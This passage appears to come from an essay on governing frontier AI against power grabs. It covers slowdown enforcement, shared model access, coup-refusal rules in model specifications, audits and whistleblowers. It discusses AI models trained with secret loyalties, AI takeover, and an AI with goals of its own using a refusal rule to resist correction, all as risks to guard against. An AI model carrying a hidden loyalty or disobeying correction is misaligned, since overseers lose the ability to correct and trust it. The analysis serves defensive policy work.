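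According to Parekh's *AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted its own wait of only 14 days. In the example above, that would stretch 120 days to 162. It also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. He called the delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so Anthropic's restraint did not slow the whole field.

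### Who would enforce a slowdown

Under Amodei's plan, regulators could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the company. A slowdown could hardly work if they could block only releases, since a company can do a great deal with a model it never releases. But an agency could abuse these powers, for instance by repeatedly delaying a company that had annoyed the president while letting a friendlier one go ahead.

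This is a realistic worry in the United States, where the bodies able to evaluate frontier models belong to the executive branch. The government was already holding back some models, with few fixed rules for doing so. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers because of officials' concerns.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objected that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the kill switch. He also argued that rules written around a few rich companies let those companies keep newcomers out. This second objection seems weaker than the first, because the proposed law would exempt smaller companies until they caught up with the leaders.

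Other critics worry that the companies would keep too much control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but finds that all his proposals benefit Anthropic. He thinks it is a mistake to let an industry design its own regulation, and wants existing regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the law more aggressively instead.

Amodei agrees that nobody should rely on big technology companies' self-regulation alone. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, quotes him as wanting federal law to set a minimum, with states free to go further in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm even if they have followed the rules. State governments and courts could therefore act if the federal agency did too little. This would be less useful to a company the agency had singled out unfairly, which would need a quick appeal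 to a court and published thresholds that applied equally to everyone, including the government's own projects. Amodei has not yet suggested specific thresholds.

Companies could also police one another. In a September letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the signatories urged frontier developers to negotiate a joint pacing framework that third parties could verify. They thought AI was moving faster than governments could, but did not see the framework as a replacement for government action. Such an agreement would not give a president the power to slow AI development, but any company could abandon it.

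Some people consider all of this too weak. More than 50,000 people signed a 2025 Future of Life Institute letter calling for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Amadori, of the campaign group ControlAI, argues that governments must restrict the development of powerful AI worldwide, since restricting only its use would come too late. Under a halt, regulators would not have to judge whether each new model was safe enough, but they would have to monitor large data centres around the world for as long as it lasted. If governments exempted their own military laboratories, a halt would give a few officials the exclusive access that Davidson and colleagues fear.

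Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Thezvi points out that this is an objection to a pause that excludes China. Amodei has not said whether he would want an indefinite pause that included everyone. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how the company would know in time.

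### Open release and shared access

Open release makes capture harder, but it also makes a slowdown harder to enforce, because a regulator who can tell five companies to wait 90 days has no way to tell everyone who has downloaded a model to do the same.

Openness could eventually concentrate power. In the darker Plateau ending from the Centre for Future Generations, governments in the United States, Europe and China respond to attacks by criminals by banning the publication of any model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The European Union gives its cybersecurity agency police powers, and small businesses have to buy protection from the closed developers. This is only a story, but it suggests why people who fear capture might support limits on the most dangerous open models, at least until defences improve.

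Between open release and secrecy, developers can share a model with several trusted institutions. Davidson and colleagues recommend different arrangements for different abilities:

- Several government bodies should oversee the development and use of military AI, but the public should not have it.
- People who protect critical systems should get cyber capabilities before anyone else, and several groups should monitor them in case they exploit flaws instead of repairing them.
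- Employees and auditors should have the same AI research tools as the company's leaders, so that nobody can create a secret loyalty too sophisticated for others to find.
- AI that gives good strategic advice should usually be public. If that is too dangerous, board members, all political parties and foreign governments should still have it.

An example with invented figures shows the trade-off. Suppose five institutions have a dangerous model. Each has a 2 per cent chance of letting it leak in a given year, and a 20 per cent chance of keeping quiet if a leader used the model to plan a coup. If the institutions act independently, the chance of at least one leak in a year is about 9.6 per cent, almost five times the chance for one institution. But the chance that all five would keep quiet about a coup is about 0.03 per cent, compared with 20 per cent for one.

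Sharing therefore looks worthwhile if the institutions really are independent. Five agencies whose heads all owe their jobs to the president might all keep quiet, yet each would still add a chance of a leak. 80,000 Hours suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States, which would give the power to run AI to people not appointed by an American president.

Davidson and colleagues warn that barring everyone from using a dangerous capability is safe only if nobody can get round the safeguards. Otherwise, the one person who got round them would have sole access to the capability.

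### Teaching AI to refuse

Developers can also try to make the AI refuse to help with a coup. Davidson and colleagues want model specifications to require that AI systems follow the law. Systems that do AI research should refuse to help anyone get round security or insert a secret loyalty. The rules have to mention secret loyalties explicitly, because inserting one may not be illegal.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, its model specification, contains a rule of this kind. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. OpenAI's Model Spec of late 2025 addresses the subject by prohibiting particular harmful uses of the company's models, such as mass surveillance, persecution, and eroding people's participation in civic life.

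Neither document binds its developer as a law would. Anthropic's rule would hinder an executive who asked a general version of Claude for help, but Anthropic writes the constitution and trains the model, so someone with enough control over the company could rewrite the rule or train a model without it. The constitution also covers only the general versions of Claude, not Anthropic's models for specialised uses.

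Even without such interference, a model might not follow the rule. Davidson and colleagues want several independent groups to test models in a wide range of situations, and they want developers to publish how well the models comply. A model's refusal to plan an obvious coup would prove little, because a plotter could divide the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Some of these tasks would be legal. Lobbying is an ordinary part of politics, and a defender looks for flaws in an army's software just as an attacker does. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend that companies keep records of users' requests and look for patterns over many conversations.

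Tests for other kinds of misbehaviour, such as the British AI Security Institute's tests for sabotage, are a poor substitute for testing whether a model would help someone seize power. A model that never sabotaged its developer's work might still help the developer's chief executive take over a country, and might even be better at it.

A rule against helping with coups could also make an AI takeover somewhat more likely. To follow it, an AI has to judge whether the people giving it orders have a right to give them. Davidson and colleagues also propose that AI systems alert outsiders when someone asks for help with a coup. If the AI judged badly, or had goals of its own, it could use the rule as a reason to disobey people who were trying to correct it.

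An AI that only refuses is safer in this respect than one that intervenes, because it leaves people in charge. But Davidson also worries that if military AI did nothing in a constitutional crisis, it would help whoever moved first. Perhaps the best compromise is an AI that refuses, informs several institutions and never uses force on its own initiative. Those institutions would still have to be able to act on what it told them.

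### Audits and whistleblowers

Audits help against both capture and AI takeover, since an auditor might find either a hidden loyalty to a chief executive or a hidden goal of the AI's own. Davidson and colleagues would give auditors access to the inside of the model, its training data, the training code and the history of changes to that code. If a company refused outsiders this much access, its own staff could do the deeper audit and outsiders could do a more limited one.

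The main weakness of Amodei's embedded evaluators is that the company lets them in and could ask them to leave. Karpf points out that government supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises some entry-level jobs at about $400,000 a year, and an evaluator earning $80,000 would probably apply for one eventually. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with the energy company Enron, whose accounts it approved before the company collapsed.

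A proposal that Anthropic published in June 2026 would partly address this problem. According to The Decoder, it would require large developers to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating and assignment system would stop developers from choosing the most lenient evaluator. Evaluators would be more independent of developers, but whoever ran the assignment system would gain influence in the developers' place.

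thezvi reports that the companies have given evaluators access, but not to everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a company could write one risk report to satisfy the law and keep its real assessment elsewhere. Audits would be more useful if someone could punish a company for failing one.

Employees can reveal problems that auditors miss. Thirteen current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic wrote in 2024 that confidentiality agreements prevented them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring those concerns, The Hill reported. Six of them stayed anonymous. Laws that protect whistleblowers could help expose a secret loyalty, a dangerous model that managers had decided to release anyway, or poor protection of the weights. These laws would help less against gradual disempowerment, since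 much of it would happen in public and without anyone breaking a rule.

Whistleblower protection works only if people are in a position to notice wrongdoing. Davidson and colleagues therefore want different human teams to control different stages of development, even after AI could do all the work, and several people to review the code. A company could also calculate a digital fingerprint from a model's weights as soon as training ended and share it with several institutions. If anyone changed the weights afterwards, the fingerprint would no longer match, but it would not reveal a loyalty that someone had inserted during training.

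### How a leader could weaken the safeguards

A leader could make many of these safeguards useless without openly abolishing them. He might classify a project so that auditors needed a clearance he controlled, replace a cautious team with AI on the grounds that the team was slow, or ask for a version of the model without safeguards, supposedly for research. Each step could have an innocent explanation, so colleagues might not object until too few of them were left to stop him.

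Davidson and colleagues accept that a powerful leader could remove many of the protections they recommend, but they give several reasons for adopting them anyway. A leader cannot unilaterally remove limits that a supplier enforces technically, or oversight that belongs to another branch of government. Protections that require little time or money are also harder to attack as wasteful. And some leaders might never seriously consider seizing power unless they saw a clear opportunity, so removing the opportunity could be enough to stop them. This seems especially true of leaders who did not start out wanting to rule.

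A safeguard against one potential usurper can help another. 80,000 Hours warns that government oversight of AI companies might make it harder for a company to seize power but easier for an official to do so. It therefore matters that a legislature and the courts can inspect what the executive does with its access, and that companies can refuse some of its demands.

Davidson and colleagues also argue that even the most powerful people have good reason to support such protections now, while none of them knows who would win a struggle for control. That reason no longer holds for someone who is confident of winning. A chief executive who is seven weeks ahead of his rivals has much more reason to accept limits than one who is three years ahead, so the best time to agree on them is before anyone has a large lead.

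### Whether warnings could start a scramble for power

Advocates of these protections have to explain what they fear in order to win support. 80,000 Hours warns that this could backfire. Publicity might give ambitious people the idea of seizing power, or alert those who would gain from concentrated power to measures they would want to block. It could also "trigger a scramble for power", in which people try to seize control because they think others are about to, much as the chief executive does in AI Futures Project's story.

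The charity suggests using less adversarial language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs". It also favours work that a plotter would find hard to use, such as better audits, over detailed descriptions of how a coup might succeed. Davidson and colleagues have published such descriptions, so they evidently think the warning is worth the risk. They are probably right about heads of state, who can see the advantage of an obedient army without reading a paper, but that reasoning would not apply to technical instructions for hiding an AI's loyalty from auditors.

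But a scramble could begin even if no one learned a new method, as long as enough leaders believed that their rivals were preparing to act. General warnings and secrecy could both strengthen that belief. Mandatory inspections of every leading company and government agency might weaken it, because leaders who could see that their rivals were not preparing a coup would have less reason to attempt one first.
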